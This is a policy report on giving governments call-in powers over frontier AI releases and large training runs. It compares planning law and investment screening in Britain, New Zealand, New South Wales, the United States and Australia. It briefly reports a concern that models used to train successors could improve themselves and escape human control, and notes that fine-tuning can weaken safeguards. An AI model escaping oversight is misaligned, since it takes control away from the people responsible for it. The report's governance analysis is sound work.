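# Central government call-in powers over frontier AI releases and large training runs

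## What a call-in power is and who decides on frontier AI now

A call-in power is a central authority's legal power to take over a particular decision that someone else would otherwise make. British ministers can call in planning applications, which local councils normally decide, and company takeovers, which buyers and sellers normally settle between themselves. In 2026, legislators, company executives and think tanks in the United States and Britain argued over whether national governments need a similar power over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

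Suppose that a developer has finished such a model and plans to release it next week.

In the United States, developers do not need permission to release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, offers a voluntary review and states that it creates no mandatory licence. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, a model that the company Anthropic had already released. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the country lacks a clear and public process for such restrictions.

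Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, according to the text on the Commission's *Article 93* page.

No UK minister or regulator has a power designed specifically for calling in frontier AI releases or large training runs. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the missing "power to stop" as one of ten gaps in British safeguards.

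### The parts of a call-in power

Few AI proposals use the term "call-in". The Atlantic Council proposes something close to a call-in power and takes some of its safeguards from sanctions and foreign-investment law, but it does not make the wider comparison with call-in powers in planning and takeovers. Based on that comparison, a complete power has eight parts, which a case passes through roughly in order.

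The trigger is the fact or finding that allows or requires the authority to act. It can be a fixed line, such as an amount of computing, or a judgement, such as a minister's belief that a model endangers national security. A developer can work out whether its model crosses a fixed line, but it has to guess what an official will judge. Developers also have to guess under Trump's order, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework built on that benchmark in August. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things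 outsiders did not know. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may need to stay secret, but it wants the criteria that expose a company to restriction to be public so that companies can plan around them.

The authority then notifies the developer that it has taken over the decision and states its ground for doing so. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

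Notice would normally begin a standstill, a period in which the activity may not go ahead. Without one, the developer in the example could release on schedule while officials were still reading the file. A standstill needs a length and a rule for what happens when it ends. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, sets both, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government would have 30 days, could add another 30, and could no longer hold back the model if it failed to complete the required review in time. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, a slow or understaffed agency would hold up the developer.

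During the standstill, the authority examines the model. How much it can learn depends on its access, which might be to the interface customers use, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the developer's own test results. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would entitle the NSA to the model itself and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

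The government can then allow the release or training run, allow it with conditions, or refuse it. A condition might require stronger safeguards, or a first release to a small group of vetted customers. Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains a version of the second option. The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

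Written reasons tell the developer what it would have to change and give a court something to review. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending public access to a model already in use, and to send that finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours.

A right of challenge lets the developer contest the decision. A court may review only whether the authority stayed within its statute and followed the procedure, or it may decide the merits afresh, which gives the developer far more protection. Trump's order provides for neither kind of review, because under a standard closing clause it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

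Last, the restriction should expire. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders last thirty days and be renewable only on new evidence, so that officials have to review the case again. A statute can also set a deadline for intervening, after which the authority may not reopen a release it let pass.

### Four arrangements that resemble it

A call-in power is most similar to a prior approval rule, and the two can coexist. Under a licensing rule, every developer above the threshold must wait for permission, whereas a call-in delays only the developers whose cases the authority selects. A British builder already needs planning permission from the council, so a call-in only changes who grants or refuses it. American and British AI developers need no such permission, so a call-in would take the decision away from the company. In this respect, calling in an AI model would be more like calling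 in a company takeover than a housing development.

A duty to notify gives the authority information but no veto. A call-in power will usually need such a duty to work, because officials cannot call in releases they have not heard about.

Testing is voluntary under Trump's order, which invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Whether developers can decline in practice is disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto preapproval regime after the action against Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also sees de facto licensing. Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without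 authority from an existing or new statute.

Unlike a call-in, an emergency shutdown order stops something already under way before the authority examines it. The Fable 5 order worked this way, and Anthropic restored global access nineteen days later. A call-in statute could include an emergency shutdown power for urgent cases, but the two powers need different safeguards because a shutdown cuts off people who already rely on the service.

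| Arrangement | What it reaches | Does the activity wait? | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-in power | Cases the authority selects | Only after a call-in | Yes |
| Prior approval | Everything above a threshold | Always | Yes |
| Duty to notify | Everything above a threshold | Usually not | No |
| Voluntary testing | Models the developer offers | Only if the developer agrees | No |
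| Emergency shutdown order | Activity already under way | It stops at once | Yes, before any full examination |

### What there is to call in

The planning minister calls in an application for a particular site. With AI, it is less obvious what would be called in, and the answer depends on a few technical terms.

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets them: the developer's computers feed the model data and adjust the numbers, over and over, until its outputs improve. Laws that need a measurable line often count the arithmetic in this process. One operation is a single addition or multiplication, and engineers estimate the total for a standard run with a simple formula:

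operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need about two months. The figure is the total number of operations, regardless of how fast the computers work, and a regulator can only infer from it what the finished model can do.

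A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level keeps rising, each law or report has to choose a cutoff, and their choices differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no threshold for computing power or number of parameters. Trump's order uses only a cyber benchmark, so a model with alarming skill in biology but modest skill in hacking could fall outside it.

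Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data, to change its behaviour or teach it a speciality. It can also weaken the model's safeguards. A decision about one version may therefore be a poor guide to the version people use a month later. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require a new review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can switch the model off. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone on the evening of the order because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence to MPs that nobody can reliably recall some models once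 they have been widely copied. A power that applies only after release would therefore come too late for open-weight models.

A call-in power that covered only public releases would not reach models that developers use internally, for instance to write software or to help train a successor. This internal use may matter more than a public release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to bar developers from using their newest models to train later ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He was concerned that the technology could begin to improve itself and escape human control.

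### The bodies that test models

Two government bodies already do much of the technical work that a call-in would require, though neither can stop a release.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name has changed because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including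 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI conduct safety reviews and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau enforce a restriction only if CAISI has issued a written finding.

The center would find that plan hard to carry out in its present condition. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise its findings. NIST does list guidance from the renamed center on preparing for incidents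 during training and evaluation, but such guidance does not show the public how a particular model performed in tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most powerful models before their release, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It still relies on developers' cooperation. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a firmer measure the government had already proposed in October, an amendment to the Cyber Security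 and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The Commons committee would go further and divide the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit deployment. Keeping UK AISI out of enforcement may help it continue to receive information that companies now share voluntarily. The Atlantic Council similarly warns that companies in the United States may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger restrictions.

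### Four positions

The dispute over who should decide has four main positions. Under executive discretion, the government intervenes case by case through general powers and pressure on companies, without a statute written for AI. Prior approval would require government permission for every training run or release above a set threshold. A statutory reserve power would let models go ahead by default and allow the government to intervene only in exceptional cases, on grounds and by a procedure set by the legislature. The fourth position, no government veto, would deny the state any power to block a model, partly because an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, as the James Madison Institute warns about vetting before release.

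## How planning law moves nationally significant decisions to ministers

Planning law gives ministers a reserve power much like the one some legislators want for AI. In England, local councils decide almost every planning application, and ministers can take over the few that matter well beyond the council's area. Those few are hard to define. The English call-in power leaves the choice to the minister. The Planning Act 2008, which covers large infrastructure, mostly uses fixed size thresholds, while New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 gives the minister a list of factors to consider. New South Wales gave its planning minister a loosely defined power in 2005 and repealed it six years later.

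### Calling in an application in England

Section 77 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* lets the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible for planning, direct a council to hand over a planning application instead of deciding it. The direction can cover one application or a whole class of them. The section sets no test of national significance or any other criterion for choosing a case.

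The criteria come from ministerial policy. In June 1999 the planning minister, Richard Caborn, told Parliament that ministers would call in only applications that raised issues of more than local importance. His examples included conflict with national policy, effects beyond the immediate locality, substantial regional or national controversy, and the interests of national security or foreign governments. The current version dates from October 2012. North West Leicestershire District Council's *Secretary of State call in for planning applications* lists its grounds, which now include a significant long-term effect on economic growth and housing across more than one council's area. *Planning Permission*, a written answer by the housing minister (Pennycook, 2026), confirmed in April that the 2012 policy still applied and would be revised. The criteria leave ministers wide discretion, since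 almost any large and unpopular scheme could count as a national controversy.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) brings cases to ministers' attention through standing directions, which require councils to consult it before they decide certain applications. The main direction, from 2024, covers applications that a council intends to grant, according to MHCLG's *Consulting the Secretary of State on planning decisions* (2026). Under a second direction, which England's chief planner explained to councils in *Update on consultation direction and call-in arrangements for large housing schemes* (Averley, 2026), a council must consult the ministry if it intends to refuse a scheme of 150 or more homes that it had not decided by May 11, 2026. Ministers then have 21 days to decide whether to call the application in. Councils can also refer cases voluntarily, and anyone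 may ask for a call-in, as Raynsford told Parliament in the 1990s in *Planning applications*.

These directions set fixed thresholds for which cases ministers are told about, and ministers then decide which to take over. In March 2026 MHCLG proposed adding refusals of commercial developments of 15,000 square metres or more to the cases it must be told about. It chose that figure by weighing the size of the schemes against the number of consultations it would receive each year. Another of its proposals depends on expert objections and hardly at all on size. Councils near the nuclear weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield would have to consult ministers before allowing even one new home in the emergency-planning zone if the nuclear regulator or the local emergency planning team had objected and not withdrawn the objection.

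Ministers can no longer call in an application once the council has issued its formal decision notice. To prevent a council from deciding while they consider a call-in, they can issue a holding direction, which is planning's version of a standstill. Originally, a holding direction could only stop a council from granting permission. In October 2025 the UK government announced that ministers would also be able to stop councils from refusing it. Baroness Pinnock, a Liberal Democrat, opposed the change in the House of Lords, arguing that it shifted the balance too far from local towards national decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

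Ministers take over a case by sending the council a letter, and they need not explain why. In 2001 the government promised to give reasons when it declined to call in an application. After a Court of Appeal judgment on that promise, the Secretary of State, Brokenshire (2019), withdrew it and announced that he would give no reasons for calling in an application or for leaving it with the council. He argued that a call-in settles who decides and implies nothing about the merits of the scheme, and that giving reasons might blur this distinction. Pennycook (2026), in *Housing*, makes the same distinction. The point about the merits is fair, but without reasons an applicant cannot check whether the minister followed the published criteria.

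The next stage is far more open. An independent inspector holds a public inquiry, which journalists may film. The parties can call expert witnesses and instruct advocates. As a safeguard, the inspector does not see the correspondence that may have led the minister to call in the case, according to the official guide, *Called-in planning applications*. Local people have six weeks from the first official letter to send their views, even if they have already written to the council. The inspector then writes a report recommending approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. The minister considers the recommendation, makes a decision, and this time explains it in a published letter. Opponents or the applicant then have six weeks to go to the High Court, which can look for legal errors and order a new decision.

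### How often ministers use the power

Ministers have always called in very few applications, and the number fell over three decades. The figures below come from a written answer to Parliament (Jones, 1995) and Brokenshire's statement. The rates are rounded.

| Period | Applications in England | Called in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 530,358 | 132 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1994–95 | 479,188 | 167 | 1 in 2,900 |
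| Yearly average, ten years to March 2019 | 480,000 | 21 | 1 in 23,000 |

In the last three years of that ten-year period, the number was below the average and still falling, from 17 in 2016–17 to 13 and then 8 (Greenhalgh, 2020, *Planning Permission*).

The scope of section 77 did not change over this period, so the fall reflects how ministers chose to use it. A later minister can choose differently, and the new duties to consult before refusals will put more cases in front of ministers. The rate also understates the strength of the power, because many of the 480,000 applications are for small works, such as house extensions, that no minister would want to decide. Large and disputed schemes are much more likely to be called in, and the possibility may influence a council even if ministers never call in its case.

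### Fixed thresholds for infrastructure

Large infrastructure projects follow another route, which Parliament created because inquiries had become too slow. The inquiry into Heathrow's fifth terminal sat from 1995 to 1999, and the government approved the terminal only in 2001, more than eight years after the application. In 2006 two reviews for the government, one by the economist Kate Barker and the other by the former airline executive Rod Eddington, recommended that ministers set national policy in advance and that an independent commission apply it to each project.

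The *Planning Act 2008* adopted this plan. It defined nationally significant projects in energy, transport, water, waste water and waste, mostly by size. As passed, for example, it covered onshore power stations of more than 50 megawatts and airport expansions for at least 10 million more passengers a year. The developer of such a project had to apply for national development consent, whether or not a minister took an interest in it. In the terms used for AI, this is prior approval, with a central authority deciding from the start instead of the local one.

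The Infrastructure Planning Commission opened in 2009 and granted its first consent, for a plant in Bedfordshire that burns waste to generate energy, in October 2011. By then Parliament was already abolishing it. The coalition government elected in 2010 objected to unelected commissioners making the final decisions on such important projects, and ministers took back those decisions in April 2012. Since then, inspectors have examined the applications and made recommendations. The episode is a limited warning for anyone who hopes to leave decisions on AI models to an expert body alone, because a new government abolished the commission before it had a record to judge.

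The planning system still has national policy statements and deadlines. A national policy statement sets out what the country needs in a given field and how the minister should weigh the harms, and the minister must generally follow it. Parliament can therefore debate the policy before a controversial case arrives. Officials have 28 days to decide whether to accept an application, and the timetable starts once they accept it. The examination may last up to six months, the inspectors' report may take three more, and the minister then has another three to decide. Ministers can extend these limits. Including preparation, the process takes about 18 months, and the government wants to cut it to 12, according to *Data Centers In The UK* (2026), an overview by the law firm WilmerHale.

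Parliament changed the regime again in the *Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025*. Ministers must now fully review and update each policy statement at least every five years, unless exceptional circumstances delay them, because an old statement can tie a decision to outdated policy. They can also make some amendments, such as those that reflect published policy, with less parliamentary procedure than before. A challenger whose case the High Court finds totally without merit can no longer take it to the Court of Appeal.

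The law firm TLT's *Goodbye statutory consultation and other planning infrastructure news* (2026) reports two further changes that took effect on July 24, 2026. Developers no longer have a statutory duty to consult local people before they apply. They can also ask the minister to let a project leave the national regime and seek permission elsewhere, and the minister must give reasons for accepting or refusing. The national regime is therefore no longer strictly compulsory for any type of project, as TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year* (2026) had pointed out in January. Developers can still use the fixed threshold to see which regime applies by default, but a minister can now move a project into or out of the national regime.

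Section 35 allows the minister to direct that a project be treated as nationally significant even if it is below the thresholds or of an unlisted type. For projects in energy, transport and the other listed fields, the minister can do this without a request once someone has applied for permission under another regime. For business and commercial projects, the minister can do this only if the developer or another qualifying person requests it.

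### Data centres as national infrastructure

Data centres joined the list of eligible business projects on January 8, 2026. No size threshold applies, and the minister decides case by case. WilmerHale lists the building's physical size and its likely economic effect on the area among the relevant factors. A national policy statement for data centres should provide a fuller test. The government said in the debate on the change that the minister would consider "all relevant matters" until then (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

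The first request came within two weeks. On January 21 the developer Slough Holdings asked for a data centre campus on a landfill site at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire to be treated as nationally significant, according to MHCLG's *Section 35 Direction Wapseys Wood* (2026). The minister asked for more information, then agreed on March 16. The decision took nearly eight weeks and settled only which route the project would follow. The campus would draw 300 megawatts, and the developer proposed a gas-fired energy centre of up to 350 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status* (2026).

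Foxglove, a campaign group, objected that ministers had let developers bypass local democracy without first publishing the policy that would govern their choices. On June 2 the technology minister still described the policy statement as forthcoming, in *Data Centres* (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later MHCLG admitted another campus, in Central Bedfordshire (*Data Centre Campus, Ampthill Road, Bedford in Central Bedfordshire*, 2026). Foxglove's complaint has force whatever one thinks of data centres, because the attraction of the 2008 Act was that ministers would set policy before taking on cases, and here they reversed the order.

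National consent benefits developers because, as Brown (2026) explains in *Planning Data Centres In The UK*, it replaces the council's decision with a fixed timetable and combines several permissions in one order. Those permissions cover matters such as land, traffic, water, power and emissions, but not what the computers will do, so a minister who approves a data centre campus has not approved any training run inside it.

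A single planning decision can allow a site big enough for many large training runs. The developer of a campus at Dartford in Kent asked for a direction in May 2026, and Burges Salmon's *Supporting Statement for S35* (2026) describes an AI data centre with 240 megawatts for computing equipment. If each chip and its share of the other hardware drew 1.5 kilowatts, the site could hold about 160,000 chips. Running at full speed, at 10^15 operations a second each, they would complete 10^26 operations in about a week. The minister would decide on the campus once, after months of examination, and its operator could then start a run of that size every week without further planning approval.

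Ordinary call-in still applies to data centres outside the national regime, and ministers can use it to help or hinder a project. On November 11, 2026, the Welsh government called in a proposed data centre in Cardiff under section 77, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Campaigners had feared that councillors would follow their officers' advice and approve it. Shipton (2026) reports in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* that the reasons in the ministers' letter included possible conflict with national policy on energy, transport and flood risk. The council owned the land and had agreed to sell it to the developer, and one councillor doubted that the council could judge the scheme independently.

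A dispute at Iver, also in Buckinghamshire, concerned how far ministers can rely on a developer's promises. The council refused a 90-megawatt data centre, but the Secretary of State approved it on appeal without a full environmental assessment. According to WilmerHale, the government later conceded that this rested on a "serious logical error". It had counted the developer's environmental commitments, such as the use of low-carbon energy, although not all of them were legally binding. Ministers could easily make the same mistake with an AI developer that promises safeguards to avoid a closer review.

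### New Zealand's list of factors

Part 6AA of New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 gives the environment minister a power that falls between open discretion and a fixed threshold. Under section 142, the minister can call in a proposal of national significance, and the Act lists ten factors the minister may consider in deciding whether a proposal qualifies. They include widespread public concern about its environmental effects, heavy use of natural resources, irreversible change to the environment, effects in more than one region, and technology that is new to New Zealand and may affect its environment. The minister may also weigh any other relevant factor, so the list affects how the minister explains a decision more than it restricts which proposals can be called in. The minister must also consider the views of the applicant and the local authority, and whether that authority has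 the capacity to handle the case.

Once the minister has called a case in, the decision passes to either the Environment Court or a board of inquiry, which the minister appoints for the case and a current or former judge chairs. The board has nine months from public notice to deliver its final decision, unless the minister extends the time, and the parties can appeal to the High Court on points of law. A board can rule against the government, as one did in 2014 when it refused the government's transport agency permission for a flyover near the Basin Reserve cricket ground in Wellington.

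The Fast-track Approvals Act 2024 added a quicker route for projects with significant regional or national benefits. The bill originally gave the final decisions to three ministers. After strong public criticism, the government moved those decisions to expert panels.

Ministers kept a narrow power to call in certain decisions that affect the Crown's land and liabilities. A panel that intends to issue such a decision must first tell the relevant minister, according to Environment Guide's *Special call in process for concession, land exchange or access arrangement*. If the minister takes over the case, the panel makes a recommendation instead of a decision. The panel can also refer a case to the minister when it lacks the information to assess the risk to the Crown. In December 2025 the government introduced two bills to replace the 1991 Act, one on planning and one on the natural environment.

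### The failure of Part 3A in New South Wales

In 2005 the Australian state of New South Wales added Part 3A to its main planning statute. The planning minister could declare a development a major project if the minister considered it significant to the planning of the state or a region. The declaration moved the decision from the local council to the minister. It also removed the need for several environmental permits, and the minister could approve many projects that the local plan prohibited.

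The government had presented the power as a way to speed up important infrastructure, but ministers also used it for private housing and shopping developments. Developers had good reason to seek a declaration, because permission to build more than the local plan allowed could multiply the value of their land. In December 2010 the state's Independent Commission Against Corruption warned that combining such wide discretion with such large private gains created a risk of corruption. By then, residents saw Part 3A as a way for developers to bypass their councils. The opposition promised to abolish it, won the March 2011 election, and repealed it with effect from October.

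The replacement kept a central power but limited how projects could be brought under it. A published policy lists the types and sizes of development that count as significant to the state. The minister can still add an individual project, but must first obtain and publish advice from an independent planning commission on whether the project is significant. The minister can disagree with that advice, but voters will be able to see the disagreement.

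### What carries over to AI

The Atlantic Council's proposal does not draw on planning law, so the comparison with AI rests on the planning statutes themselves.

The most useful lesson is to separate the decision to call in a case from the decision on its merits. English inspectors do not see the letters that prompted the call-in, and New Zealand's minister refers the case to a board. An AI statute could let a minister call in a model but require technical evaluators to reach their findings without knowing which outcome the minister preferred. The New South Wales system suggests a further safeguard when a case is called in, which is when the applicant has most to gain from political favour. Requiring ministers to publish independent advice on why a model was nationally significant would make it harder for them to use the power to reward one company or punish another.

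A law could also adapt the single-home rule proposed for Aldermaston and Burghfield, requiring developers to refer any model, whatever its size, if a body such as UK AISI had raised an objection that remained unresolved. This would catch small but dangerous models that a compute threshold missed, but only if the institute had been able to test them.

Other parts of planning law depend on the planning authority already holding an application, with drawings and supporting studies, before anyone may start building. A model release comes with no such file, so an AI statute's duty to notify would also have to specify what the developer must hand over.

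This also changes the effect of delay. If a planning minister is slow, the building does not go up, and the developer bears most of the cost. A holding direction is therefore useful but not essential in planning. A call-in power over AI releases would be nearly worthless without a standstill on the release while the minister decides.

Planning deadlines would also be too long for frontier AI. New Zealand's nine months is the shortest full timetable among these regimes, while the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give American officials at most 60 days. Planning decisions can take this long partly because an application changes little while inspectors study it, and English officials allow changes after a call-in only in exceptional cases. An AI developer may revise its model several times in nine months, which would leave the findings out of date.

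The rarity of English call-ins also does not carry over to frontier AI. Ministers can call in as few as one application in 23,000 because councils handle the rest. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and together they release at most a few dozen a year. A government that called in just three could be intervening in a tenth of the year's releases. Developers would learn very little from a promise to use the power only in exceptional cases, so the law itself would have to describe what counts as exceptional.

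## How investment screening lets ministers call in private transactions

Company takeovers are a closer comparison with AI releases than planning is, because ministers take the decision away from private companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets British ministers call in deals that may threaten national security. A Cabinet Office minister makes the decisions, and the department's Investment Security Unit handles the cases. The Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones.

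### Deals that companies must report

Regulations under the Act list 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including defence, energy, data infrastructure and AI. According to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms*, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval if its stake in a company active in one of these areas in the UK would rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer may face civil and criminal penalties.

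Schedule 3 to the regulations currently defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way that approximates human cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. A company that researches AI or develops products using it is on the list only if the work is for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The schedule has no compute threshold. A frontier developer with British operations would probably qualify through its cyber security work, however capable its models were in other fields.

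This definition predates ChatGPT, and in March 2026 the government announced a narrower one in its response to a consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The new schedule would cover companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most companies that only use them. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's promised changes did not include one. Ministers had not yet put the new regulations before Parliament when Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* reviewed the regime's first five years. An AI statute would need a faster way to update its definitions, because frontier models go through several generations in nearly five years.

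### Deals that ministers can call in anyway

Ministers can also call in deals outside the compulsory list. They must reasonably suspect that someone has gained, or is about to gain, control of a company or an asset, and that this may create a risk to national security. Even a small stake counts as control of a company if it gives the holder material influence over the company's policy. Ministers must act within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of its completion, but the five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify the deal and did not.

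Imperial College London's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* advises the university's staff that companies may notify a deal voluntarily to find out whether the minister will call it in. After clearing a deal, the minister can call it in only if someone gave the government false or misleading information.

The Act does not define national security, but ministers cannot call anything in until they have published a statement on how they expect to use the power and laid it before Parliament. If either House rejects the statement within 40 days, ministers must withdraw it, but any call-in notices they have already given stay valid. This is a stronger check than the one on the English planning criteria, which are ministerial policy that Parliament does not vote on.

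The current statement describes three kinds of risk. Target risk concerns what the company or asset does. Acquirer risk concerns characteristics of the buyer that suggest a danger, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. Control risk concerns how much power over the target the buyer would gain.

Opinions differ on how well companies can predict a call-in from this. In the government's consultation, 78% of respondents said they understood what made a call-in or a final order more likely. However, only 36 people or organisations answered through the online portal, and 39% of those were law firms. Dan Spacie argued in September 2026 that it was uncertain which capabilities a government concerned with sovereignty would decide Britain must control. His guest commentary, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, was published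 by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

### Deadlines and orders

Once the government accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. After a call-in, it has another 30 working days to assess the deal and can extend that period by 45. The minister and the buyer can also agree on more time.

If a deal was outside the compulsory list, the minister must make an interim order to pause it, because a call-in does not do so automatically. The order can prevent the parties from completing the purchase or sharing sensitive information while officials investigate.

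At the end of the review, the minister clears the deal or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the deal or unwind it. Before making an order, the minister must be satisfied that the risk more likely than not exists and that the order is necessary and proportionate. Conditions have typically included keeping a capability in the UK, information-security controls, and limits on transferring intellectual property or data, according to The National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*.

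The government must publish a notice of each final order, but need not publish anything about a deal before then. The law firm Dechert complains in *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) that the annual reports do not explain which concerns led to particular call-ins. Companies can therefore see the criteria and the number of cases, but they learn little about how ministers apply the criteria to particular deals.

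### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, the period covered by the latest annual report. Of these, 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were late applications to validate deals already completed. The government reviewed 1,220 notifications and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, making 60 in total. The minister made nine final orders and blocked one deal outright, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

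Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions* compares the last four years.

| Year to March | Notifications reviewed | Called in after notification | Share called in | Called in without notification | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 766 | 55 | 7.2% | 10 | 15 |
| 2024 | 847 | 37 | 4.4% | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,079 | 49 | 4.5% | 7 | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,220 | 54 | 4.4% | 6 | 9 |

Ministers call in about one in 23 notified deals. This is a far higher rate than in planning, mainly because the compulsory notification list and companies' own caution have already narrowed down which deals ministers see.

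The government expected about 100 call-ins a year but has averaged around 55. This suggests that ministers do not always stretch a broad power, but the evidence covers only takeovers, where a government also wants the investment.

Buyers associated with China accounted for about 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins. But British buyers were associated with five of the nine final orders, so the government also uses the Act against domestic companies.

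A harmless deal typically takes about eight weeks from submission to clearance, longer than the 30-day statutory limit suggests. The government met that limit in every case, but the median decision on a compulsory notification took 29 working days, or about six weeks. The 30 days also start only when officials accept the notification as complete. The median wait for acceptance rose from seven working days to 11 in a year, as the number of notifications grew.

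After a call-in, the statutory clock stops while the parties answer formal requests for information. Dechert reports that deals cleared without conditions took a median of 24 working days by that clock, but 47 when the stopped days are included. Deals that ended in a final order took a median of 97 working days from the call-in, nearly five months. If an AI statute copied these rules, a review with a 30-day limit could take twice as long, especially if evaluators had to keep asking the developer for better access.

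### The American and Australian versions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals under the Defense Production Act 1950, but only those with a foreign buyer or investor. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, which consists of government departments and White House offices. Most notices are voluntary, but the parties must report certain deals involving critical technologies or foreign governments. The committee can also examine a deal that nobody reported.

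CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. It can suspend a pending deal and impose conditions, but only the president can prohibit a deal or order a buyer to sell. The president has 15 days after the committee finishes to decide.

The conditions for approval can extend well beyond what most people would call security. In 2025 President Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, a purchase that President Biden had blocked. In return, the companies gave the government a "golden share", which gives it a say over matters such as plant closures. A company that needs a quick decision has little bargaining power, and an AI developer would have even less if its model might be out of date in a few months. An AI statute should therefore limit the subjects that conditions can cover.

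In Australia, the Treasurer decides whether foreign investments can proceed, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board. Foreign investors must notify the government of certain purchases in sensitive businesses and land before they go ahead. Since 2021, the Treasurer has also been able to call in many other foreign investments that may raise national security concerns, for up to ten years after they take place. An investor can avoid a later call-in by notifying voluntarily. The Treasurer normally has 30 days to decide, or up to 120 with extensions, and can impose conditions, prohibit a purchase or require a sale. Under a separate last-resort power, the Treasurer can reopen an approved investment if the investor misled the government or if the business or its circumstances have changed materially.

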